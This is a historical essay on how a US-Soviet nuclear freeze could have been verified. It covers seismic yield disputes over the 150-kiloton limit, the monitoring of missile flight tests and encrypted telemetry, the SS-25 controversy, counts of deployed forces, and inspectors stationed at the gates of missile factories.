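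Much of the gap between 5 kilotons and Sykes's 1 kiloton came from a disagreement about high-frequency waves. Evernden and others calculated that 25 stations inside the Soviet Union and 15 outside could detect a fully muffled 1-kiloton test by recording waves at about 30 cycles per second. Their critics thought the models were too simple, and pointed out that almost nobody had recorded such waves in Soviet territory. Early results from the western United States were discouraging, but the rock there absorbs high frequencies more strongly than Soviet rock does, so only stations inside the Soviet Union could have settled the disagreement.

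Sceptical scientists objected to a total ban itself. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, an article from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that even an extensive internal network could not be guaranteed to identify every explosion. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms" for the same reason. Sykes also accepted that some tests would always be too small to identify. But he and Evernden doubted that a country would risk even one test if it expected a 30 percent chance of discovery, and a new weapon usually requires several tests.

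### The charge that Moscow broke the 150-kiloton limit

The Nixon administration did not base the 150-kiloton limit on what seismometers could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993) recounts that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then insisted on at least 150. Stations around the world could easily detect explosions of any of these sizes, but it was hard to tell whether a given Soviet test was 140 kilotons or 240.

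Analysts estimated a test's yield by averaging its body-wave magnitude over many stations and converting the average with a formula based on tests of known yield in Nevada and at the French site in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of passing waves. The main Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and an analyst who uses the Nevada formula will overestimate its yield.

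American scientists had known about this since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton test called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

The conversion formulas have the form mb = A + B log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The government's own values of A and B were secret, but illustrative ones show how much they matter. Take 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for eastern Kazakhstan, and suppose a Soviet test measures 6.1:

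- With the Nevada formula, log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons.
- With the Kazakh formula, log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, so the yield is about 160 kilotons.

The first result looks like a flagrant violation. The second is so close to the limit that ordinary measurement error could explain it.

Surface waves offered a check because they depend much less on the rock beneath the site. When Sykes and Evernden applied the Nevada formulas to Soviet tests, the yields calculated from body waves were more than four times as large as those from surface waves. They concluded that the body-wave formula was wrong for Kazakhstan and that none of the Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, although several had come close.

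In 1976, as soon as the two countries began observing the limit, the Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. An intelligence agency might reasonably err in that direction when assessing a threat, but the same estimates made legal tests look like violations when the government used them to judge compliance. Through the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

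Random error added to the confusion. Officials said that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. This was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less at under one in 40. Such a test was just as likely to be measured at over 600, and a Soviet planner could not control the direction of the error.

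The factor of two was also pessimistic. If analysts combine n independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√n, or about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. But combining methods does not remove an error they all share, such as a wrong assumption about the rock. Somebody had to measure a Soviet explosion of known size to correct that kind of error.

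### What settled the dispute

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

Gorbachev's government also let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site. Moscow had agreed to an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk during the test-ban talks in 1979, but Washington backed out because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. This time the American party was a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. It reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and the two organisations installed three temporary stations around the site in Kazakhstan.

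At first there were no nuclear tests to record, so the scientists used chemical explosions of known size. A station clearly recorded a 10-ton blast 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time. The stations showed that seismic waves travelled well through Soviet rock and that the Soviet government would tolerate foreign instruments. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 more stations under the US Geological Survey. The White House rejected the plan, but its officials kept complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union.

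The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. Officials said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But it needs the host's cooperation for every test and cannot detect a secret one, so it could not help verify a total ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed further limits on testing, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw these limitations as "virtues", since time spent on CORRTEX would slow the push for a total ban.

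In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries used CORRTEX at both the Nevada and the Kazakh sites. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140, as planned. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it may well have been, because the excess was well within CORRTEX's margin of error. But the administration had been less willing to allow for measurement error when readings of Soviet tests were above 150.

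The Office of Technology Assessment had reviewed those readings a few months earlier. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the measurements will come out higher. The office found that every Soviet reading was consistent with a yield of 150 kilotons or less. It also cited statistical studies, including one from Livermore, that concluded the Soviets were observing a limit. Livermore's finding is especially persuasive because the laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour a test ban.

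Administration witnesses told a House committee that the office's study was "flawed". When the committee asked for technical evidence, they supplied none.

Hafemeister, who had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, credits the 1988 experiment with persuading the executive branch that the seismologists were right about the geology. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its measurements matched the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations in February 1990. Hafemeister calls this a reversal, though the administration still cited "past evidence" suggesting that some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the 150-kiloton treaty that September, 16 years after Nixon signed it.

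Paine had argued for the freeze and later worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, so his account of the administration's motives is partisan, but the measurements do not depend on it. The Soviets were probably innocent of this charge, though they were guilty at Krasnoyarsk. American analysts had spent more than a decade estimating a correction that the two governments could have measured with a few shared explosions. The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify it partly because they doubted the yield estimates.

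A freeze would have avoided this argument, because any nuclear explosion violates a total ban, whatever its size. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons and lowering it as the network proved reliable. That would have given seismologists time to test their claims, but the dispute over yields would have continued.

### The tests that remain

Seismology alone could not rule out tests well below a kiloton, and it might not rule out muffled tests of a few kilotons. How much this matters depends on what a country could learn from such tests.

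Hafemeister writes that a country can build a simple fission bomb without testing it. Most experts assume that a country would need tests to build a reliable hydrogen bomb or a boosted primary, the small fission bomb, strengthened with tritium, that sets off a modern hydrogen bomb. A full-scale test of either device produces more than a kiloton. In 1995 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, concluded that tests below 500 tons would add little to confidence in the American stockpile. JASON was judging a mature arsenal after some 1,000 tests, and a country with less experience might learn more from such small tests.

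Tests below a kiloton would therefore have done little for a Soviet programme to develop new strategic warheads, especially if a freeze had also stopped missile flight tests. Tests of 1 to 5 kilotons are more worrying, because a muffled test of a boosted primary could fall in that range and the experts disagreed about what an internal network could identify there. If Sykes was right, the network would probably have caught such a test. Under the more cautious estimate, the Americans would also have had to rely on satellites, leaks of radioactive gas and defectors.

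The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provided for a far larger network than Sykes had proposed, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 11 stations to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. Hafemeister expected the seismic stations to detect an unmuffled explosion of about 1 kiloton almost anywhere. Adding data from regional stations would lower this threshold to tenths of a kiloton in many places. Identifying an event as an explosion requires a stronger signal than detecting it, typically by about half a magnitude unit.

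North Korea announced six underground tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. Richards and Kim (2009), in *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*, judged that no country could expect to hide a test of military significance. However, because North Korea announced its tests, they are little evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country was determined to muffle.

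American senators were less convinced, and they voted the treaty down in October 1999 after repeatedly citing poor verification in the debate. Sykes (2000) criticized their claims in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*. Once the treaty enters into force, members can demand an on-site inspection if 30 of the 51 countries on its executive council agree, but it had not entered into force when Richards and Kim wrote.

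Without inspections, an accusation of a very small muffled test is hard to settle. A 300-ton nuclear explosion in a good cavity could produce a low-frequency signal like that of about 4 tons of chemical explosive. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a network sensitive enough to detect signals of that size in the Soviet Union would also pick up 1,000 to 10,000 chemical explosions a year. A seismic record could show that something happened at a suspicious place and time, but the accuser would need other evidence that it was nuclear, and the accused would have just as much trouble proving that it was not.

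## Checking missile flight tests and deployed forces

A country can't hide an intercontinental missile in flight the way it can muffle a small underground nuclear explosion. Nearly everyone in the freeze debate accepted that the United States would see such a flight, but they disagreed about whether analysts could tell a new missile from an old one and how much Soviet engineers could learn without flying a missile.

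### What a test flight revealed

The Soviets tested intercontinental missiles at Tyuratam, in Soviet Central Asia, and at Plesetsk, in the north-west. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, named both ranges and required the Soviets to report any new one. It did not require advance notice of test missiles launched one at a time within Soviet territory, so American analysts had to spot the preparations in satellite photographs.

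Infrared satellites then detected the launch, and listening posts and the Rhyolite satellite recorded the telemetry the missile transmitted as it climbed. Radars tracked what the missile released and followed the dummy warheads to impact. Photographs showed the missile's approximate size. Analysts relied heavily on the telemetry to work out weights.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a test missile typically transmitted data on 40 to 60 channels, covering its trajectory, speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead release. Analysts could combine channels to calculate weights that photographs could not show.

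Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the last stage burns 50 kilograms of fuel a second and expels the gas at 2,800 metres a second. The thrust is 50 × 2,800, or 140,000 newtons. If an instrument on board reads an acceleration of 70 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the remaining mass is 140,000 / 70, or 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 800 kilograms of that, the missile is carrying 1,200 kilograms.

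That payload is the missile's throw-weight. It consists of the reentry vehicles (the casings that protect the warheads on the way down), the "bus" that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or heavier ones, so the SALT negotiators wanted to limit it.

### Why one hidden test would not have been enough

Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas wrote in their model freeze for the Federation of American Scientists that validating a new missile or a major modification took 20 to 30 firings. They expected American sensors to monitor a series that long with high confidence.

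The arithmetic supports them. If analysts had only a 10 percent chance of recognising each illegal flight, they would have a 93 percent chance of recognising at least one of 25. At 20 percent a flight, the figure is over 99 percent. This assumes that the chance of detecting each flight is independent of the others. A trick that hid one test might well hide the next, though it would have to work against every sensor on all 25 flights.

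The Soviets could have deployed a missile after fewer tests, but would have had less reason to trust it. Carl Duckett, the former CIA science chief, told the Federation of American Scientists hearing in September 1982 that the Soviets tended to test weapons exhaustively before deploying them. Richard Garwin thought missiles needed flight tests more than warheads needed explosive tests. A missile has many small parts, such as seals. Engineers can check many of them on the ground, but Garwin found the proof of an actual flight "compelling".

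The Soviet SS-16 shows how a test ban can keep a missile from becoming reliable. The third stage of this three-stage intercontinental missile failed repeatedly in the early 1970s, and SALT II then banned the missile's testing, production and deployment. The ban mattered because the medium-range SS-20 used the same first two stages, and a working third stage might have turned SS-20s into intercontinental missiles. The Soviets kept between 40 and 200 SS-16s in a warehouse at Plesetsk. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the activity there a probable violation, while conceding that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". The Federation of American Scientists replied that nobody had flown the missile since 1975 and that it had never worked well. Even if the administration was right, a Soviet commander could not have relied much on the stored missiles.

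### Telling an old missile from a new one

Unlike Forsberg's freeze, SALT II allowed missile flights, so its negotiators had to define what counted as a new missile. Each side could test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. Any other missile had to match a type that had flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages and in the kind of fuel, liquid or solid, used in each stage. Its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight had to stay within 5 percent of that type's, with an exception for missiles carrying fewer warheads or decoys.

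The one permitted new type had no original to compare it with, so the treaty allowed its design to change during flight testing before a baseline was set. The baseline was its measurements at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. After that, the 5 percent rule applied.

The Carter administration at first wanted to ban nearly all modifications, including better guidance and new reentry vehicles. The Soviets objected, and so did the Pentagon, because it was planning modifications of its own. Changes of less than 5 percent would also have been hard to detect. One senior official said the result would allow the Soviets "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". In particular, they could make their missiles as accurate as they liked.

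### Coded telemetry

Checking throw-weight to within 5 percent required readable telemetry, which SALT II only partly protected. Either side could encrypt its test data except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty", but the treaty did not say which channels had to stay unencrypted. According to *SALT Shakers*, an article on the dispute, both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and more specific limits would have required the Americans to disclose what they could intercept.

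The weakness was obvious before the two sides signed the treaty. In July and December 1978, the Soviets heavily encrypted data from two tests of their SS-18 missile, including data that analysts needed to work out its throw-weight. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Soviet ambassador a note saying that the treaty should ban any encryption that impeded verification, as it had in those two tests. The ambassador accepted the note, but the Soviet government would not directly acknowledge that such encryption would be a violation.

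From 1981 the Soviets encrypted much of the telemetry from their new missiles. Estimates of the share reportedly ranged from 30 to 98 percent, mostly because outsiders knew so little. When the Reagan administration complained in 1983, Moscow reportedly offered to discuss it if Washington would name the channels it needed. American officials answered that the Soviets already knew which ones. Naming them would have given away little, because the Soviets could hardly block a channel more thoroughly than by encrypting it, and Moscow would then have found a refusal much harder to explain.

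Opponents of arms control saw a broader campaign of concealment. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, citing unnamed intelligence experts, reported that the Soviets were also jamming American satellites and timing the interference to missile tests. The Federation of American Scientists thought encryption did limited harm, since radars, satellites, ships and aircraft also tracked the flights and nobody needed telemetry to count missiles. But monitors did need it to determine throw-weight, which the two governments began arguing about in 1983.

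### The SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviets tested a missile that the Americans called the SS-24, and declared it the one new type they were allowed. On 8 February 1983 they tested another, the single-warhead SS-25, from Plesetsk. The Soviets said this was a modernised SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s. Only 60 SS-13s entered service, and most American officials had forgotten about them when they negotiated the rule.

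*Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press report in the CIA's files, gives the two governments' later positions. The American arms control agency said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, said the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's.

For Akhromeyev to be right, the American ratio of 1.5 would have to fall to 1.05, which would require errors of about 20 percent in each estimate, in opposite directions. Those would be large errors, but the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's weights because its surveillance was much poorer in the 1960s. Encryption obscured data on the SS-25, and American ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action during at least one test. In March 1983 Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast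 evidence" of a violation.

A second charge was that the SS-25 could carry extra warheads. SALT II required the reentry vehicle on this kind of single-warhead missile to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that a government could not build a missile with spare capacity and add warheads later. American intelligence estimated the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 percent. The Soviets said it was over 50 percent and hinted that they had flown a lighter instrument package in place of the real reentry vehicle. The federation pointed out that even 40 percent would leave room for at most one more warhead.

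The SS-25 probably violated the 5 percent rule, or at least its purpose. American sensors detected the missile's first flight, but the Americans could not prove a violation because they lacked a good measurement of the older missile, first flown in 1965, with which it had to be compared. Under Forsberg's freeze, the flight itself would have been a violation, whatever the missile weighed.

The negotiators of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) returned to the problem. They settled the definition of a new missile last, according to *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator's recollections. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed over lunch that throw-weight could rise by 21 percent before a missile counted as new. The looser rule was easier to enforce. The two throw-weight estimates would each have to be accurate only to within about 11 percent to show that an apparent 50 percent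 increase exceeded the 21 percent limit. Under the *Throw-Weight Protocol* (U.S. State Department), the country developing a missile also had to calculate its maximum throw-weight under agreed conditions, and the other side could then compare its own observations with the declared figure.

### Duckett's five years

At the September 1982 hearing, the chairman, Alton Frye, asked whether American sensors could distinguish routine firings of old missiles from tests of important new components. Duckett said the sensors would detect any significant change in a weapon's overall capability. For a freeze of about five years, he was "very confident" of detecting significant changes fairly early in a program, particularly in intercontinental missiles. But he was not comfortable with a prolonged freeze.

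Duckett had left the CIA in 1976, so his knowledge of the sensors was several years old. But he had no stake in the freeze and said he had arrived at the hearing biased against it. His doubts about the long run concerned evasion rather than the sensors. No one had lived under such an agreement before, and given enough time, people might find inventive ways around it.

The obvious way around a ban on missile flight tests was the space program. Satellite launchers and intercontinental missiles use much the same technology, and SALT II exempted space launchers from its limits. Duckett described how engineers could test a new guidance system at length on space rockets without putting it on a missile. When the freeze ended or collapsed, they might have it ready for production within months. He did not know how to deal with this "in terms of surefire verification", but he didn't think it was a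 reason to stop considering a freeze.

Garwin noted that countries were constantly launching satellites on rockets equivalent to military missiles. If a treaty banned military firings, he expected these peaceful rockets to become more like military ones, and engineers would use them for tests. The United States had already used a Titan rocket to place several communications satellites in orbit at once, and the device that released them could have served as a bus for warheads. Garwin therefore saw no advantage in banning every missile firing and would have allowed occasional ones to check reliability.

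Forsberg replied that the Soviets would need a large and expensive program to adapt civilian technology for weapons, then test, produce and deploy it, and that they would probably get caught. Observers could look for new guidance hardware when crews serviced the missiles. She also knew of no advance that would significantly change the military balance, and thought it foolish to give up a freeze because a few existing weapons might improve slightly.

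Her reply works better against cheating during a freeze than against breakout, the rapid expansion that might follow one. In Duckett's example, engineers leave the missiles alone until the agreement is over, so an observer at a silo would find nothing. Garwin thought such preparation was likely. He said that in a freeze with a fixed term, both sides would spend the time developing things, and there would be "almost irresistible pressure" to deploy them at the end instead of renewing the agreement. Duckett was willing to vouch for the sensors for about five years, and Forsberg's freeze would have lasted five or ten.

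A space launch is still an incomplete missile test. It tests the engines and the separation of the stages, and engineers can check the guidance by comparing the intended orbit with the actual one. But a satellite does not come back down through the atmosphere toward a target. Duckett had himself argued against American proposals to rely on tests in space for this reason, though he would not rule them out over many years. A more accurate Soviet missile would mainly have threatened American silos. Paul Warnke told the same hearing that he saw no threat to American missile submarines in the foreseeable future, so the United States could still have retaliated after this kind of breakout.

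In 1993 Russia launched a satellite on a rocket based on the SS-25 missile and made at the same plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Modifies Missile for Satellite Launch*. By then the START negotiators had written special statements on mobile space launchers and on telemetry from objects in orbit. Both are in the Federation of American Scientists' list of the treaty's documents.

### Counting silos, submarines and bombers

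Deployed forces were easier to check because a launcher stays in service for years, so a satellite that misses it once can photograph it later. Missile silos are large, and their locations were known. SALT II banned additional silos and prohibited silo covers that impeded verification. Analysts could count a submarine's launch tubes and follow the boat to sea. The Soviets declared their totals in 1979. The Heritage Foundation's 1982 figures were close to those totals for everything except bombers.

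| Soviet force | Declared under SALT II, 1979 | Heritage Foundation, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 950 | 989 |
| Bombers | 156 | 835 |

The exact match for land-based missiles is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone compiling a list in 1982 could have consulted the Soviet declaration. Still, Heritage used the figure to argue that the Soviets were ahead, and did not suggest they had hidden silos. The small gap for submarines may reflect older missiles on diesel boats, which SALT II left out.

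The two bomber figures differ because Heritage included medium-range aircraft and SALT II did not. The most disputed medium-range aircraft was the Backfire. Leonid Brezhnev promised Jimmy Carter in writing not to give it the range to strike the United States, and confirmed that the Soviets would build no more than 30 a year. Analysts could count Backfires on a runway from satellite photographs, but could not use them to settle whether a bomber that might refuel in the air counted as intercontinental.

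### Mobile launchers

The SS-20, which carried three warheads and threatened Western Europe and Asia, was harder to check because it travelled on a vehicle that could leave its base and hide in a forest. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, testified in 1979 that counting mobile missiles was more difficult than counting silos but "a manageable task". To keep a useful force secret, the Soviets would have to hide its production, support and training as well as its launchers. Brown warned that the uncertainty would grow if the Soviets made special efforts to hide the missiles or did without central bases, though this would also make the missiles harder for their crews to operate.

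The Reagan administration's own statements supported him. Officials complained that the SS-20 was too mobile to target, but they regularly published the exact number of launchers and how many bases were at each stage of construction. They were sure enough of these figures to accuse Moscow of breaking its own moratorium on SS-20s in Europe by finishing bases it had already begun. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, also announced that 72 mobile SS-25s had entered service, though he could not prove what an SS-25 weighed.

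The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 offered a partial check on the administration's SS-20 count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* reproduces the treaty's data exchange, in which Moscow declared 484 deployed launchers. This total covers every type of Soviet intermediate-range missile, including older ones, so it sets an upper limit on the number of deployed SS-20 launchers but can't confirm the administration's exact count.

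The exchange revealed more about the missiles. The Soviets declared 470 deployed intermediate-range missiles of all types and 356 that were not deployed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that they had eliminated 654 SS-20s by May 1991. At least 184 SS-20s must therefore have been off their launchers at the time of the exchange, and a count of launchers would have missed them.

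Cruise missiles were smaller still. Paine and Karas expected to monitor ground-launched ones through their transport vehicles, guards and main bases. Sea-launched ones could fit on ordinary warships and attack submarines, so they suggested confining nuclear ones to vessels that already had a recognised nuclear role. A retired intelligence official told them that each side knew fairly well which of the other's units really had nuclear missions, because those units had special training, communications and security. On that basis they claimed moderate to high confidence in monitoring a cap on dual-capable systems. That seems optimistic for sea-launched cruise missiles, because nuclear and conventional ones can look alike and the same ship can carry either.

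### What photographs could not show

Heritage quoted Charles Burton Marshall's point that big things are easier to monitor than small ones, fixed things than mobile ones, and outsides than insides. By that standard, a warhead is hard to monitor because it is small and sits inside a nose cone, and guidance software is harder still because it is not visible at all.

SALT II used flight tests instead of photographs to limit warheads. If the Soviets had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, the treaty treated every missile of that type as carrying multiple warheads. It also barred them from adding more than they had already tested, which was ten for the SS-18. To stop crews from rehearsing with an eleventh, the treaty also counted each manoeuvre the bus made to aim and release a warhead, even if it released nothing. The rule could overstate a force. The United States had tested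 its Minuteman III with seven warheads but never deployed it with more than three, and had to promise separately to stay at three. But an overcount is safer for the verifier than an undercount, and a Soviet commander who secretly added warheads would have been relying on an untested arrangement.

No such rule covered accuracy. Radars might have shown dummy warheads landing closer together, but the Americans could not be sure where the Soviets had been aiming. If a freeze had let each side keep firing old missiles to check their reliability, Soviet engineers could have used those flights to test new guidance software. Forsberg's ban on all firings would have left them with only ground tests and space launches.

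## Checking that missile factories had stopped

The sensors that would have detected a banned flight test were much less useful for detecting banned production, because a missile under construction does not fly, transmit telemetry or sit in a silo. American analysts would have had to confirm that known missile plants had closed and that the Soviets were not building missiles elsewhere. Freeze supporters had a good case that analysts could check the known plants, but their case that analysts could detect secret ones depended more on assumptions.

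### Plants the Americans already knew

In July 1981 two officials of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Major General Richard Larkin and Edward Collins, described the Soviet arms industry to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. They counted 134 major final-assembly plants for weapons and more than 3,500 supporting installations. One table listed 49 plants for "missile materiel", and another gave Soviet missile output by type for each of five years.

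Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas quoted this testimony in the Federation of American Scientists' model freeze. They argued that after more than 20 years of observation, the United States knew the Soviet missile industry well enough to tell whether the main assembly plants had shut, and very likely whether the plants that made missile stages and reentry vehicles had too. The figures support this less than they seem to, because the 134 plants made weapons of every kind and "missile materiel" is vague enough to cover components and short-range missiles. The list also leaves out any plant the agency had not found.

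But the argument about closed plants does not depend on the count. Nothing would go into or come out of a closed plant, so almost any activity there would be suspicious. If a plant is allowed to keep working within a quota, analysts have to count what it makes.

Suppose satellites get a clear view of a factory's rail siding one day in five, and each missile leaves on a different day. If the plant is allowed to ship 30 missiles a year, analysts will see about six when it ships 30 and about seven when it ships 36. A few extra cloudless days could easily account for that difference. If the plant is supposed to be shut but ships six missiles, analysts have a 74 percent chance of seeing at least one, which would be enough to show a violation.

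Exceptions to a freeze therefore matter. Forsberg would have let each side build replacements of the same type, so missile plants could have stayed open under a quota. The outline Paine presented at the Federation of American Scientists hearing in March 1983 was stricter. It would have stopped work on missile stages as well as final assembly, and either side could have resumed production only through a negotiated exception, which would take effect after a review conference held every five years. Space rockets would have complicated either version. The satellite launcher that Russia flew in 1993 came from the same plant as the SS-25 missile, so a freeze that exempted space launchers could have allowed a missile plant to keep operating.

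According to the National Academies' summary, supporters argued that satellites could confirm a shutdown with little difficulty, particularly with modest cooperative measures and periodic inspections. Paul Warnke thought a production ban would need inspectors, but in 1982 nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would let them near a missile factory.

### Inspectors at the gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the production of a whole class of missiles, including the SS-20. It also introduced portal monitoring, in which inspectors live beside a factory and check everything leaving it that is large enough to contain a banned item. No earlier arms agreement had put an American or Soviet weapons plant under round-the-clock inspection, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

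Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans arrived on 2 July 1988 at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled SS-20 missiles. On the same day, Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 Soviet inspectors reached Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987.

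Samarin's team had the simpler job. Hercules no longer made the banned motors, but 400 to 500 vehicles a week still passed through the gates of its 185-acre plant, according to the official history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The first stage of a Pershing II was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The Americans had to declare any vehicle big enough to hold one and send it out along a special road, where the inspectors checked the cargo with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The inspectors also watched the other exits and walked the two-mile fence at random times.

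Votkinsk was harder because it was still assembling missiles. The Soviets wanted to keep making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Its first stage was similar to the SS-20's, and the SS-25 left the plant in a similar canister on a similar railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors relied on differences in the missiles' stages. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20's.

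The Americans could not enter the factory to measure that 20-centimetre difference, so Soviet negotiators proposed letting them use sensors outside it. Inspectors weighed and measured each railcar large enough to carry a banned missile. The railcar then passed through an X-ray system called CargoScan, which showed the length and diameter of the missile's second stage inside the closed canister. Eight times a year, inspectors could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

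The chance that eight openings would catch cheating depends on its scale. If a plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one was an illegal SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. With five illegal missiles the chance would be 42 percent, and with 20 it would be 91 percent. Openings alone could therefore have deterred a large program but not a small one, which is why the Americans cared so much about X-raying every car.

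American inspectors waited almost 21 months to X-ray missiles leaving the Soviet plant. Until then they relied on measurements, patrols and opened canisters. The crisis came just after the X-ray system, CargoScan, was ready, and the Federation of American Scientists account describes it in detail. Soviet officials objected to the arrangements for X-ray safety, storage of the magnetic tapes and joint operation. When a missile came out of the plant on 1 March 1990, they refused to let the Americans scan it. The Americans watched the railcar until the evening of 9 March, when the plant's officials took it away. The Americans had the canister opened before it left, but two more missiles left that day without an X-ray. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the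 end of the month.

The dispute would have been more serious if the inspectors had been the only check on the SS-20, or if Moscow had wanted to stop cooperating. The inspectors knew at once that the Soviets had denied them a right, and exactly which railcars were involved. A satellite analyst who missed a shipment under cloud would not have known that anything had been missed, or which railcars to ask about.

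Portal monitoring could have made a freeze with replacements much easier to check, because inspectors who examine every large shipment can enforce a quota. But posting 30 inspectors at each of the 49 plants on the 1981 list would have taken 1,470 people. Most of those plants probably did not need a permanent post, and the INF negotiators agreed that even Votkinsk might not need one. After the treaty's second year, if the Soviets went 12 months without assembling any missile that looked like a banned one, both countries would lose the right to keep inspectors at the gates.

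### Missiles outside the known plants

William Arkin of the Institute for Policy Studies told the Federation of American Scientists at the March 1983 hearing that the monitoring the United States already did routinely would make any militarily significant secret production or deployment "impossible" during a freeze of about five years. This was a general conclusion, and he also called for a tremendous amount of further research on warhead technology.

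The better argument for his position resembled Harold Brown's point about mobile missiles, that a secret force needs much more than launchers. According to the National Academies' summary, supporters argued that such a force also needs support equipment, trained crews, guards, communications and a chain of command, each of which gives analysts another chance to notice it.

Reagan administration officials thought verifying production would become unmanageable, and that secret activity could seriously endanger the United States. Some defenders of SALT agreed about smaller systems. Their doubts are reasonable. Analysts knew a great deal about the plants they had found, but this was little help in estimating how many they had missed. If the Soviets cheated, they would also choose a site and a building to avoid detection by American satellites, which they had no reason to do for most of their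 older plants.

The argument about crews and support equipment applies to a new force in the field, but not to extra missiles of a type a government already deploys. The government can build these and store them in a warehouse, because existing crews know how to fire them and existing launchers can carry them.

Anyone who used the number of deployed SS-20s to judge how many the Soviets had built would have guessed far too low. The CIA's *The SS-20* put the deployed force at 252 missiles in mid-1981, with a note that this left out "refire missiles", the spares that crews could load once a launcher had fired. In September 1985 the Pentagon's figure for deployed missiles, which was also not meant to include spares, was 441, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Trick Suspected*. Harahan records that the Soviets later destroyed 654 SS-20s, 213 more than the Pentagon's figure, though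 some of the 213 may have been built after 1985.

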